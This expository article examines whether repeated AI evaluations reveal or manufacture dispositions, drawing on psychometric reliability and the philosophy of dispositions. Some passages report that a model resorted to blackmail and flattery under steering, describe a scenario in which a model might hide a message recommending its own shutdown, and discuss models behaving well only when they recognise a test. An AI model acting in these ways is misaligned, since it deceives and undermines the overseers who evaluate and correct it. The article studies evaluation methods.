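# Test-retest reliability as a way to tell whether an AI evaluation reveals a model's disposition or creates it

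## What separates a disposition that a test reveals from one that it creates?

Test-retest reliability is the consistency of a test's results when the same subject takes the test more than once. Psychologists have long used it to judge questionnaires and ability tests, usually expressing it as a number called the reliability coefficient. It has a newer use in artificial intelligence, where researchers now test language models for traits, biases and dangerous tendencies as well as for skill. When a test finds a tendency, the model may have had it all along, or the test may have produced it. Repeating the test may help show which is true, but how much it helps depends on what changes between runs and on what it means for a model to have a tendency.

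### Models, prompts and tests

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer other text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a user gives it some text, called a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities. Software then samples one token, meaning it draws the token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next one.

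Temperature and the random seed affect which token the model draws. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(score / temperature), so a lower temperature favors high-scoring tokens more strongly. If "yes" scores one point higher than "no" and no other token is possible, the model answers "yes" about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 88% at temperature 0.5. The random seed is the number that initializes the random-number generator, so a new seed can produce a different answer to the same question.

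Fine-tuning is further training on additional data after the initial training. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how input becomes output. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its parameters and architecture. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the phrasing of the prompt, the temperature, the seed, and any instructions a company inserts before the user's first message. They admit that this boundary is largely conventional, but it is useful here because it separates the model from the test.

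Some evaluations test a model's capabilities, or what it can do, and others test its propensities, or what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. It finds the best allocation when those factors are absent but keeps producing unfair ones when they are present. In their account, more capability never hurts, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. They imagine a system that likes red and has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even the slightest preference for red leads to failure, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also classes misalignment as a propensity, defining it as a propensity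 to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

Capabilities and propensities call for different evidence. A failed attempt is fairly weak evidence about a capability. Harding and Sharadin describe Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but gets some wrong in a badly lit room. The poor light hurts his performance but leaves his competence intact. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws the same distinction between possessing a capability and successfully showing it. A claim about a propensity, however, must include the conditions, because saying that a model "tends to" do something means little without saying when. The tester's choice of conditions can therefore decide the result.

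### Fragility, finks and mimics

Capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, which are standing properties that make a thing respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. The standard example is fragility. A glass that sits untouched in a cupboard for fifty years is still fragile. The obvious definition, which philosophers call the simple conditional analysis, is that a thing is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) cites explicit versions in Ryle, Goodman and Quine. If this definition were right, striking a thing once would be a perfect test of whether it was fragile.

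C. B. Martin published the standard counterexample in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagines a dead wire attached to an "electro-fink", a machine that detects the touch and responds "by making the wire live for the duration of the contact" (quoted in *Minkish dispositions*). The wire is dead, but it would conduct if a conductor touched it, so an electrician who tests it that way will get the wrong answer every time. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) calls this a finkish lack, in which the stimulus meant to test for a missing disposition supplies it.

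In a mimic case, an object behaves as if it had a disposition that it never gains. Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of The Colors*, imagines a gold chalice that is not fragile and an angel who finds it so garish that he has decided to shatter it when it falls. Lewis gives a similar example in the Hater of Styrofoam, who hears the distinctive sound of someone striking a styrofoam dish, comes over and tears the dish apart. The wire does become live for a moment, whereas the angel shatters the chalice without making it fragile.

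A result is manufactured when the test's wording, format, scenario or training produced it and the tester wrongly attributes it to the model. The test can act as a fink, which gives the model the disposition, or as a mimic, which produces the behaviour without the disposition. Fine-tuning is the clearest example of a fink, since evaluators who train a model on examples of the behaviour they are looking for may leave it with a tendency it did not have before. A prompt can do something similar for as long as the conversation lasts, because every later token depends on the text so far. Harding and Sharadin give an example of a mimic in which a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the correct answer without doing the addition.

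Some philosophers, including Choi and Gundersen, deny that the wire is dead. They hold that a wire attached to an electro-fink is live, so the simple definition stands. Lewis replies that an exact copy of the wire with no machine attached is plainly dead, and that two things alike in every internal respect and subject to the same laws of nature ought to have the same dispositions. Language models can actually be duplicated in this way. Anyone who has the parameters can run two identical copies under different prompts, and any difference in behaviour, apart from random variation in sampling, comes from the prompts.

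Such a difference does not prove that the test created the disposition, because an existing disposition may need a trigger to show, as a fragile glass needs a blow to break. The dispute is usually over how broad a disposition the tester claims to have found. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) told models to commit to one specific recommendation, because without that instruction most models frequently replied that both options were possible. The paper's justification is that a non-committal model often still has an inclination that users can bring out. That may be true, but a model with no inclination would also pick an option if the prompt demanded one. Either way, the model is disposed to choose this option under this instruction, but more evidence is needed to show a broader preference that would appear elsewhere.

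Under Lewis's repaired definition, a thing has a disposition, roughly, if it has an internal property that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response, provided the property lasted long enough after the stimulus arrived. A test reveals a disposition when the model had that property before the test, so the evidence should address whether it did.

### Why might a chatbot say that it fears deletion?

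Suppose a tester types "You must be frightened of being deleted, aren't you?" and the chatbot says that it is. At least four explanations fit this reply.

The model may have a lasting trait, such as a desire to avoid deletion. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out a dispositionalist view of desire, on which this would require dispositions that hold across many actual and possible circumstances. The model would steer away from deletion when it had the chance, for example, and raise the subject unprompted. Research on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, reviewed in Zare's *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), gives the idea some support. Researchers altered the model's internal representations of emotion concepts, which changed how often it resorted to blackmail or flattery. Zare adds that a representation can drive behaviour without anything being felt, and that it does not amount to a stable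 character. The trait at issue here is therefore a tendency in behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything.

Or the question, which asked about terror and deletion, may have prompted the model to role-play. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that dread being switched off, so the model may have answered as a character in one of those stories would.

A habit of agreeing would explain the model's answer equally well, because the tester suggested that answer. This habit is a form of response bias, a tendency to give a certain kind of answer regardless of the question's content. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) draws a comparison with people, distinguishing someone who revises a belief because the evidence has changed from someone who changes position to satisfy authority.

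Finally, one striking transcript is enough to make a headline, and a tester can get one by chance. If the model gives this reply one time in twenty, a tester who asks twenty times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Four kinds of repeat

Asking again can mean four different things. An identical rerun gives the same test to the same model, so that only chance differs. A reworded rerun changes the wording, order or layout and keeps the meaning. A cross-method rerun aims a different kind of test at the same property, for instance by watching what the model does in place of asking it. A retrained copy is a new model that developers train by the same recipe with a different random seed. The four explanations lead one to expect different results:

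| Explanation | Identical rerun | Reworded rerun, with the suggestion removed or reversed | Cross-method rerun | Retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting trait | Fear recurs | Fear recurs | Model acts to avoid deletion | Recurs if the recipe produces the trait |
| Role-play | Fear recurs | Recurs where the wording still cues the part | Fades if nothing in the task cues the part | Probably recurs |
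| Habit of agreeing | Fear recurs | Answer follows the suggestion | No special concern about deletion | Probably recurs |
| Chance | Fear is rare | Fear is rare | No pattern | No pattern |

The first column of results explains why an identical rerun is the weakest of the four. It can rule out chance, and the other three explanations all pass it. (A rare reply that turns up at a steady one in twenty is still a fact about the model, just a much smaller one than the single transcript suggested.)

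Rewording a question is more informative than repeating it. If the original question suggests that the model fears deletion, the tester can ask neutrally, "Are you frightened of being deleted?", or suggest the opposite, "You don't mind being deleted, do you?" A model that merely agrees will answer the last version by saying that it does not mind. Zare notes that researchers have not systematically tested whether emotion representations stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not, so we should not assume that a model would pass. Results from questionnaires are discouraging. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau et al., 2026) tested 13 models on two personality inventories under five very different personas, and also varied the wording of the persona, the instructions, the items and the answer symbols without changing the meaning. For a substantial share of items, these rewordings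 accounted for more of the explained variation than the personas did. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger models may be more consistent.

Measurements taken inside a model have the same problem. One common method averages a model's internal activity over prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracts the average over prompts that read like ordinary use. The difference is taken as a measure of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that the choice of prompts determined the sign of a published result about how this awareness changes with model size, and that a single design could reproduce both published signs. The order of the models changed with the prompts, so averaging over prompts would have helped, but adding test items would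 not.

To separate a trait from role-play, a tester has to observe the model in tasks as well as question it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a battery that tests each disposition in chat and, where the disposition can show itself in action, in a task with scripted tools. Covering this much left only about 25 probes for each dimension, so the run could detect only large shifts. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable task for testing fear of deletion, in which a model chooses which messages a chief executive sees and one message recommends discontinuing the AI. If the model hides that message, the cause could be self-preservation, or the scenario may have been designed so cleverly that it would have elicited almost any behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore argue for changing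 one thing at a time, such as whether the model is under threat, and measuring how much the behaviour changes. A task can contain a role-play cue as easily as a question can, so adding tasks helps only if they leave out the cue.

Retraining a model with different random seeds helps show whether a disposition comes from the training recipe or from a single run. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) describes an early case in which researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT with different seeds to produce 100 sentiment classifiers, all with similar accuracy on data like their training data. If 90 of 100 such copies professed a fear of deletion, the fear would not be an accident of one training run, but if only one did, the fear might still be a real disposition of that copy. A habit of agreeing could also appear in all 100, since the same recipe may well instil it each time.

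### The criterion, and how it fails

Under the simplest version of the criterion, a result that recurs when the test is repeated reflects the model's disposition, and a result that doesn't recur is a product of the test. This is a sensible first rule, but it can be wrong in either case.

A test can give perfectly repeatable results even when it creates the disposition it measures. A dead wire that becomes live whenever it is touched conducts on the hundredth touch as it did on the first, and a model instructed to output 57 will do so every time. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose checking that the output changes when it should, as well as that it stays the same when it should. If the model is really adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The model instructed to output 57 fails the first check. One could test a chatbot that professes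 fear of deletion the same way, by asking whether it is afraid of being renamed. If it professes just as much fear, the fear has little to do with deletion.

A real disposition can also give unstable results. In Johnston's third case, which he calls masking, packing inside a fragile cup keeps it from breaking. Martin's machine can also run in reverse, as a reverse-cycle fink, so that a live wire goes dead when touched. A model's abilities can be masked too. Harding and Sharadin point out that changing the prompt, or even the way software splits text into tokens, can raise a model's score on a task while the underlying ability stays the same. A more worrying case, similar to the reverse-cycle fink, is a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use. *Alignment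 Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a limited result that when a model can recognise an evaluation and the number of tests is finite, good behaviour in the tests does not uniquely identify the underlying alignment. Such a model might misbehave only in the few runs where it fails to notice the test, and a tester who trusted the simple criterion would dismiss those runs as noise.

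## What does reliability mean in psychometrics, and what can be inferred from it?

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, has exact definitions of noise and of the score that remains once the noise has averaged out. These definitions are narrower than the everyday meanings of the words. A reliable test ranks its subjects in much the same order each time, but it may not measure what it is named after.

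### Observed score, true score and error

Classical test theory begins with the equation X = T + E, where X is a subject's observed score, T is their true score and E is error. The idea goes back to 1888, when Francis Edgeworth applied the astronomers' theory of errors to the marking of student essays. Astronomers who measured a planet's position several times got slightly different answers and averaged them. Edgeworth proposed treating the average judgment of competent critics as an essay's true mark, and each critic's departure from it as an error.

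A true score depends on the test, unlike a planet's position, which exists whether or not anyone measures it. In the standard definition, which Lord and Novick set out in a 1968 textbook, a person's true score is the average they would get over endless repeats of the same test under the same conditions. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* calls this an operational definition, meaning one that theorists chose for mathematical convenience. Error is the difference between the observed score and the true score, so errors average zero by definition.

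People remember their answers, learn and get tired, so nobody can repeat a test on them under the same conditions. Lord and Novick addressed this with a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. A researcher asks Mr. Brown whether he favors the United Nations, erases his memory of the question, asks again, and repeats this many times. Mr. Brown's true score is the proportion of favorable answers. The experiment is practical with a language model, because a tester can start a new conversation with the same parameters and, if the software has no memory feature, nothing carries over from the last one. If a model professes fear of deletion in 5 of 100 new conversations that start with the same prompt, its estimated true score on that prompt is 0.05.

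A model can have a true score on a test that doesn't measure any underlying attribute. Suppose a tester asks each of several models for a number between 1 and 10, then adds the number of commas in that model's reply to a question about France. Each model's average total over repeats is its true score, and the scores might well be reliable. It would still be odd to say that the models differ in some underlying quality. *Revisiting reliability and measurement precision* explains that classical test theory estimates the random error in a score regardless of how many different things the score combines.

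Psychometricians also disagree about the definition of a true score. *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* argues that true scores are poorly defined in most applications of a common reliability statistic, partly because the definition doesn't specify what kind of randomness to average over. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* drops the brainwashing thought experiment and allows any variables to be true scores if they are uncorrelated with the remaining errors. For a language model, averaging over random seeds gives a different true score from averaging over wordings, so testers have to say which average they mean.

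### Three ways to estimate reliability

Reliability is the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If lasting differences between subjects contribute a variance of 8 and error contributes 2, reliability is 8/10, or 0.8. Researchers can't observe true scores directly, so they estimate the ratio in one of three ways.

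The test-retest method gives the same test twice to the same group and correlates the two sets of scores. If each subject's true score stays the same and the errors are independent, the only thing the two sets share is the true scores, and the correlation equals the reliability. Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, works out what happens when those assumptions fail. If R is the reliability, s the correlation between true scores on the two occasions and c the correlation between errors, then:

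test-retest correlation = s × R + c × (1 − R)

If a test has a reliability of 0.9 and its subjects change a little between sessions, so that their true scores correlate at 0.8, the retest correlation is only 0.72, assuming independent errors. A test with a reliability of 0.5 can have a higher retest correlation if its subjects are perfectly stable and its errors correlate at 0.8. The result is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9, which would be excellent by many textbooks' standards. A tester who sees only the 0.9 cannot tell whether the test is reliable or the same errors occurred in both sessions.

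Errors correlate when something irrelevant to the attribute affects both measurements, and rerunning an identical prompt keeps all of its irrelevant features the same. Strictly speaking, Lord and Novick define the true score to include any influence that recurs on every repeat, which is another reason not to confuse the true score with the attribute.

The parallel-forms method uses two versions of a test that are supposed to be equivalent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, adapts the method as a rerun of the test with prompts that are worded differently but have the same meaning. Strict equivalence is demanding because each subject must have the same true score on both versions.

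Internal consistency is the degree to which the items on a test correlate with one another. It can be estimated from a single sitting, usually with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. When items have equal variances, alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81, and twenty such items give 0.90. A longer test can therefore have a higher alpha even if its items are no more closely related. Items may also correlate for reasons other than the trait being measured, such as a habit of agreeing with every statement.

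What counts as error differs among the three methods. Error includes changes between sessions in retesting, those changes plus the effects of wording in parallel forms, and differences between items in internal consistency. A statement such as "the test has a reliability of 0.85" is therefore incomplete without the method.

### The limit on what an unreliable score can predict

Random error weakens the correlation between a test and anything else. Psychologists call this attenuation, and Charles Spearman worked out the correction for it in 1904. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, give the formula:

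true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Because a true correlation cannot exceed 1, an observed correlation should not exceed the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose a questionnaire about honesty has a reliability of 0.40 across a group of models, and a researcher uses it to predict how often each model lies. Even if the researcher measured lying perfectly, the correlation could be no higher than √0.40, or about 0.63. If the measure of lying had a reliability of 0.50, the limit would fall to about 0.45. A weak correlation between what models report about themselves and what they do may therefore come from noisy measurement rather than a real gap between the two.

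The correction can be large. Hedge and colleagues gave about 100 students two tasks that required holding back a key press. Scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.52 before correction and 0.90 after. The researchers warn that the corrected value is itself an estimate built from other estimates, and they use it only as an illustration.

High reliability allows a measure to correlate strongly with something else but does not cause it to. For example, the number of letters in a model's name is a perfectly reliable measure, but it predicts very little.

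Human personality questionnaires give a sense of what good retest correlations look like. When 110 students took the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 twice, eight weeks apart, the correlations for its five broad traits ranged from 0.76 to 0.84. Individual questions are less reliable than broad trait scores. On another questionnaire, the HEXACO Personality Inventory-Revised, the median retest correlation was 0.88 for broad traits and 0.65 for individual questions.

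A test-retest correlation of 0.80 is much less impressive for identical reruns of models than for people. In eight weeks a student may fall in love, fail an exam or forget every answer from the first session, and people's scores reach 0.80 despite such changes. Time doesn't change a fixed set of parameters, so running the same prompt on the same models next month is no harder a test than running it again in a minute, unless the company has changed the model behind the name.

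### Why a coefficient needs a population

Reliability measures how large the differences between subjects are relative to error, so it requires more than one subject. A single model has only one true score, which has no variance. The tester can still measure how much that model's results vary from run to run. If 25 runs have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5 points, their average has a standard error of 5/√25, or 1 point. The standard error is useful for judging the precision of the average, but it is not a reliability coefficient.

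The choice of population can greatly change the reliability coefficient. Suppose each model's score on a safety test varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Across a group of similar models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.25), or about 0.14. Across a mixed group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, it is above 0.99, even though the test and its run-to-run error are the same.

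Hedge and colleagues found this pattern in some of the best-known experiments in psychology. In the Stroop task, people name the color of the ink a word is printed in, and they are slower when the word names a different color. A large replication project reproduced this effect in every attempt. Yet when students repeated the task three weeks later, the reliability of their individual slowing was only 0.60 in one sample and 0.66 in another. Almost everyone slows down by a fairly similar amount. Hedge and colleagues call this the reliability paradox, because the uniformity that makes an effect easy to replicate also makes it a poor measure of individual differences.

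Another of their tasks, the flanker task, shows how much reliability depends on the people tested. Participants report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. The typical measurement error was 15 milliseconds in both samples, but reliability was 0.40 in one and 0.57 in the other. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance may explain some of the gap. The measure was a difference between two reaction times. Such a difference is often less reliable than either time alone, because subtraction removes much of the variation between people and leaves the error. The same can happen when a tester scores a model by the difference between its answers to two versions of a prompt.

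If every available model flattered its users to exactly the same degree, a test of flattery would have a reliability of zero across those models, even though they all flatter. A low reliability coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a particular model lacks a tendency. The size of the effect and how much it varies within that model are better evidence.

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that poor retest reliability also shrinks the apparent differences between groups, although it is commonly believed to affect only comparisons between individuals. A researcher comparing open-weight models with closed ones would have this problem too.

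### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory combines every kind of error in a single term, E. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and 1970s to separate these kinds of error. In their theory, a facet is any feature of the testing conditions that could have been different. For a language model, the facets include the seed, the wording, the answer format and the grader. A researcher varies the facets systematically, estimates how much variance comes from each, and then calculates how consistent scores would be if particular facets changed.

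Suppose a tester gives several models a questionnaire about caution, using several wordings and several runs of each, and finds these variances:

- 4 from lasting differences between models, which hold across wordings;
- 6 from the interaction between model and wording, meaning that one model looks more cautious under some wordings and another model under others;
- 2 from everything else, chiefly chance variation between runs.

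If the tester runs the same prompt twice, the interaction between each model and the wording recurs and looks like a lasting difference between models. The expected correlation between the two runs is (4 + 6)/12, or 0.83. If the tester wants to know how the models would rank under other wordings, the interaction counts as error, and the coefficient for a single score is 4/12, or 0.33.

Running the same prompt more times barely raises the coefficient across wordings. Averaging a thousand runs almost eliminates the residual variance of 2 but leaves the wording variance of 6 unchanged, so the coefficient rises only to 4/10, or 0.40. Averaging one run from each of ten wordings divides both variances by ten and gives 4/(4 + 0.6 + 0.2), or 0.83 again.

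| Design | Conclusion the tester wants to draw | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | Models would rank similarly on this prompt again | 10/12 | 0.83 |
| One prompt, one run | Models would rank similarly under another wording | 4/12 | 0.33 |
| One prompt, 1,000 runs | Models would rank similarly under another wording | 4/10.002 | 0.40 |
| Ten wordings, one run each | Models would rank similarly under ten other wordings | 4/4.8 | 0.83 |

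The 0.83 from running one prompt twice shows that the models differ consistently in how they answer that prompt, while the 0.83 from ten wordings shows that they differ consistently across wordings of that kind. The second finding is much closer to what people usually mean when they call one model more cautious than another.

These coefficients concern rankings. A wording that makes every model look equally more cautious leaves their order unchanged, but it can change whether a model passes a fixed mark. If such shifts added a variance of 3, the coefficient of a single score for that purpose would drop from 4/12 (0.33) to 4/15 (0.27).

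Adding wordings also fails to reduce some errors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the variation that shrinks as a tester adds items, wordings and runs from the effects of choices such as temperature and scoring method, which remain unless the tester changes the design. If one lenient grader marks the answers to all ten wordings, averaging the scores doesn't remove the leniency. The wordings must have the same task and answer format, or they may measure different things.

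In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) applied this theory to preferences relevant to AI welfare. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory between conversations and human oversight, using five question formats and five runs of each. One format required a choice between two outcomes, and another required an exchange rate between them. Three models, including Claude, returned too few usable scores, so the analysis covers the profiles of the other five. A model's profile is how its scores for the 15 outcomes differ from the other models' scores.

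The variance in a model's profile that was consistent across formats was 0.028, the variance that changed with the format was 0.196, and the run-to-run variance was 0.328. For one format run once, the coefficient across formats was therefore 0.028/0.552, or 0.051. Doubling the runs in the full design from five to ten raised its coefficient from 0.348 to only 0.378, while doubling the formats raised it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

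Hung's figures also show that an identical rerun can mislead. The variances imply that if a researcher averaged five runs in one format and then repeated the exercise in the same format, the two sets of profiles would agree at about 0.77, close to the human benchmarks. Across formats, the coefficient for the same data is only 0.096. The results varied by outcome, and the coefficient for attitudes to human oversight was much higher, at 0.894. Even so, a welfare researcher who relied on one format could get stable answers that mostly reflected the format.

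Reliability estimates from so few models should be treated with caution. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed five models across four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds, which are the software and instructions that organize a model's work on a task. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking of models could be anything from useless to very good. About 59% of the variance came from the interaction between model and benchmark, which means that a model that did well on one benchmark often did less well on another. Testers can easily add runs and wordings, but a precise coefficient requires a fair number of different models, and the supply of those is limited.

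### Agreement between similar and different methods

Generalizability theory treats question format as one more facet. An older paper, Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), explains why testers can learn something from changing the format or method that they can't learn from repeating the test. It defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and treats agreement between methods as different as possible as evidence of validity. Reliability and validity lie on a continuum, with an immediate retest at one end and, for example, a questionnaire compared with observed behaviour near the other.

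Campbell and Fiske argued that every test combines a trait with a method. A score on a written honesty test reflects both honesty and how the subject responds to written tests. Repeating the test repeats both, so it can't separate them. To do that, they proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits, even ones that share a method.

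One of their examples comes from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. These are the correlations for two of the traits, with reliabilities in parentheses:

| | Courtesy, peer rating | Honesty, peer rating | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, peer rating | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, peer rating | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
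| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The peer ratings are reliable enough, at 0.82, but the children may simply have rated classmates they liked as good at everything. A child's peer rating for courtesy correlates at 0.74 with the same child's rating for honesty and at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word test. Some of this disagreement comes from the word test's low reliability of 0.28, since the two reliabilities together limit the correlation between the measures to about 0.48. Correcting for this raises 0.13 to about 0.27, still far below 0.74.

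A researcher with only one method can easily miss such a problem. In another of Campbell and Fiske's examples, interviews produced a correlation of 0.64 between attitudes toward one's father and toward one's boss, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. The researchers also used a checklist of descriptive traits. Attitudes toward the father correlated at 0.40 across the two methods and attitudes toward the boss at −0.10, so the apparent attitude to authority came largely from the interview.

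Hung's question formats showed the same pattern. Asking models to choose between two outcomes and asking them to predict that choice produced almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.99. Two formats that raised a stated cost until the model stopped collecting points correlated at 0.86. But the choice format correlated with those two at only 0.01 and −0.29. Hung notes that the negative figure might come from a wording error, since part of one format was new to the study. Even if that figure is ignored, a researcher who had used only the choice and prediction formats would have seen near-perfect agreement and learned little about whether the preference appeared elsewhere.

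Whether a tendency counts as an effect of the method or as the trait being measured depends on what the tester wants to know. Campbell and Fiske observe that some researchers study the habit of agreeing that others treat as a nuisance. A researcher who measures sycophancy in chatbots, for example, is studying a tendency that would spoil the results of a personality questionnaire.

Agreement between different methods is strong evidence but not proof. Campbell and Fiske accept that methods are rarely fully independent, and a questionnaire and a task can agree because both prompt the model to play the same role. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because one of the methods may be bad.

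### Must the attribute exist?

The professional standards for psychological testing, as Lin summarizes them, treat validity as a property of a particular interpretation of a score, which depends on the evidence for that interpretation. A questionnaire that is valid for people is not automatically valid for a language model, because the score may mean something different for a different kind of respondent. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a simpler and stricter definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This is a realist view because it requires the attribute to exist. Even high correlations are only evidence that the two conditions hold.

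Lin argues that the requirement matters especially for language models, because good statistics don't establish what a score refers to, or whether it refers to anything. A model may agree with the statement "I worry about the future" on every run and in every wording. Lin writes that anxiety in people presupposes experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has shown that current models have these. One response is to claim only that the test measures a standing tendency to endorse worried statements. A model that feels nothing might have that tendency, and a test could be valid for it without being valid for anxiety. It is easier to show that a narrower attribute like this exists, but it is less useful for predicting what the model will do elsewhere.

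The causal condition is in some ways easier to check in a model than in a person. Researchers cannot raise a person's anxiety without changing anything else, but they can alter a model's internal representations and see whether its scores change, much as researchers did with emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A change would show that the representation affects the score, but the experiment alone cannot settle whether the representation should be called by the attribute's name.

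The realist definition must also require that the attribute existed before the test, or it can't separate a tendency that the test reveals from one that the test creates. Without this requirement, a wire attached to Martin's electro-fink would satisfy the definition, because the wire really is live at the moment of contact and that causes the meter to move.

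## How much do results change when only chance changes?

Chance variation between identical reruns of a language model evaluation comes from more than the random sampling of tokens. Even when the tester's settings stay the same, rounding errors, other customers' traffic, new software at the company hosting the model, and the program that grades the answers can all change the result.

### Variation at temperature zero

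Testers often try to remove the randomness of sampling by setting the temperature to zero. The software then picks the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding. In theory, the same prompt then always gives the same text.

In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same request even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to a Qwen model at that setting. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

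The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the additions. A tester's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference determines which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix slows the model down, though less than it did at first. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

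Changing the hardware can also change results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With numbers stored in a common 16-bit format, the standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, it was zero. The two models that don't write out long reasoning, which gives small differences more room to grow, varied by less than 2 points on the same problems.

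### When agreement means little

Temperature zero sometimes does make a model's output fully repeatable, and perfect agreement is then trivial. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had three models each sort answers to a German survey into categories twice. Mistral NeMo returned exactly the same categories both times, for a reliability of 1.00. But the second round only repeated the computation of the first, so the reliability would have been 1.00 even if most of the categories had been wrong.

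Greedy decoding also hides how close a decision was. Suppose a model at temperature 1 answers "yes" 51% of the time and "no" 49%. At temperature zero it will answer "yes" every time, just like a model that favors "yes" by 99 to 1. Because these answers are identical by design, twenty of them amount to one observation. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that treating dependent answers as independent exaggerates the evidence.

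A cache can also make results look more stable than they are. If the software stores an answer and returns it whenever the same request arrives, 100 requests produce one real answer and 99 copies. A prompt cache doesn't cause this problem, because it stores only the work already done on the input and the model still generates a new answer. A tester can check for copied answers by asking twice for a long story at temperature 1, since two identical stories would almost certainly mean that the second was a copy.

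### Changes behind the model's name

The company that hosts a model may also update it, or the software that runs it, without telling anyone. But a change in results between Monday and Tuesday may not be due to an update, because results may vary just as much within a single afternoon.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to use a language model to judge unfinished arithmetic solutions. They decided in advance that 99% of requests repeated a day later had to agree, but only 78 of 100 did. In a follow-up, agreement was 0.805 for repeats on the same day and 0.800 for repeats on different days, so ordinary noise explained almost all of the disagreement. Consistent results were hard to get because the model had to rank ten candidates that were often nearly tied. Changing the host didn't solve the problem, as median agreement at four providers ranged from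 0.74 to 0.88. The technical details that the providers returned with each answer didn't predict which would be more stable.

Averages over many questions can be much steadier than single answers. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models the same questionnaire items eight months after an earlier study. The models' scores on the two 24-item scales correlated at 0.93 between the two rounds, even though the answers were sampled at temperature 1 and the providers had changed their systems in the meantime.

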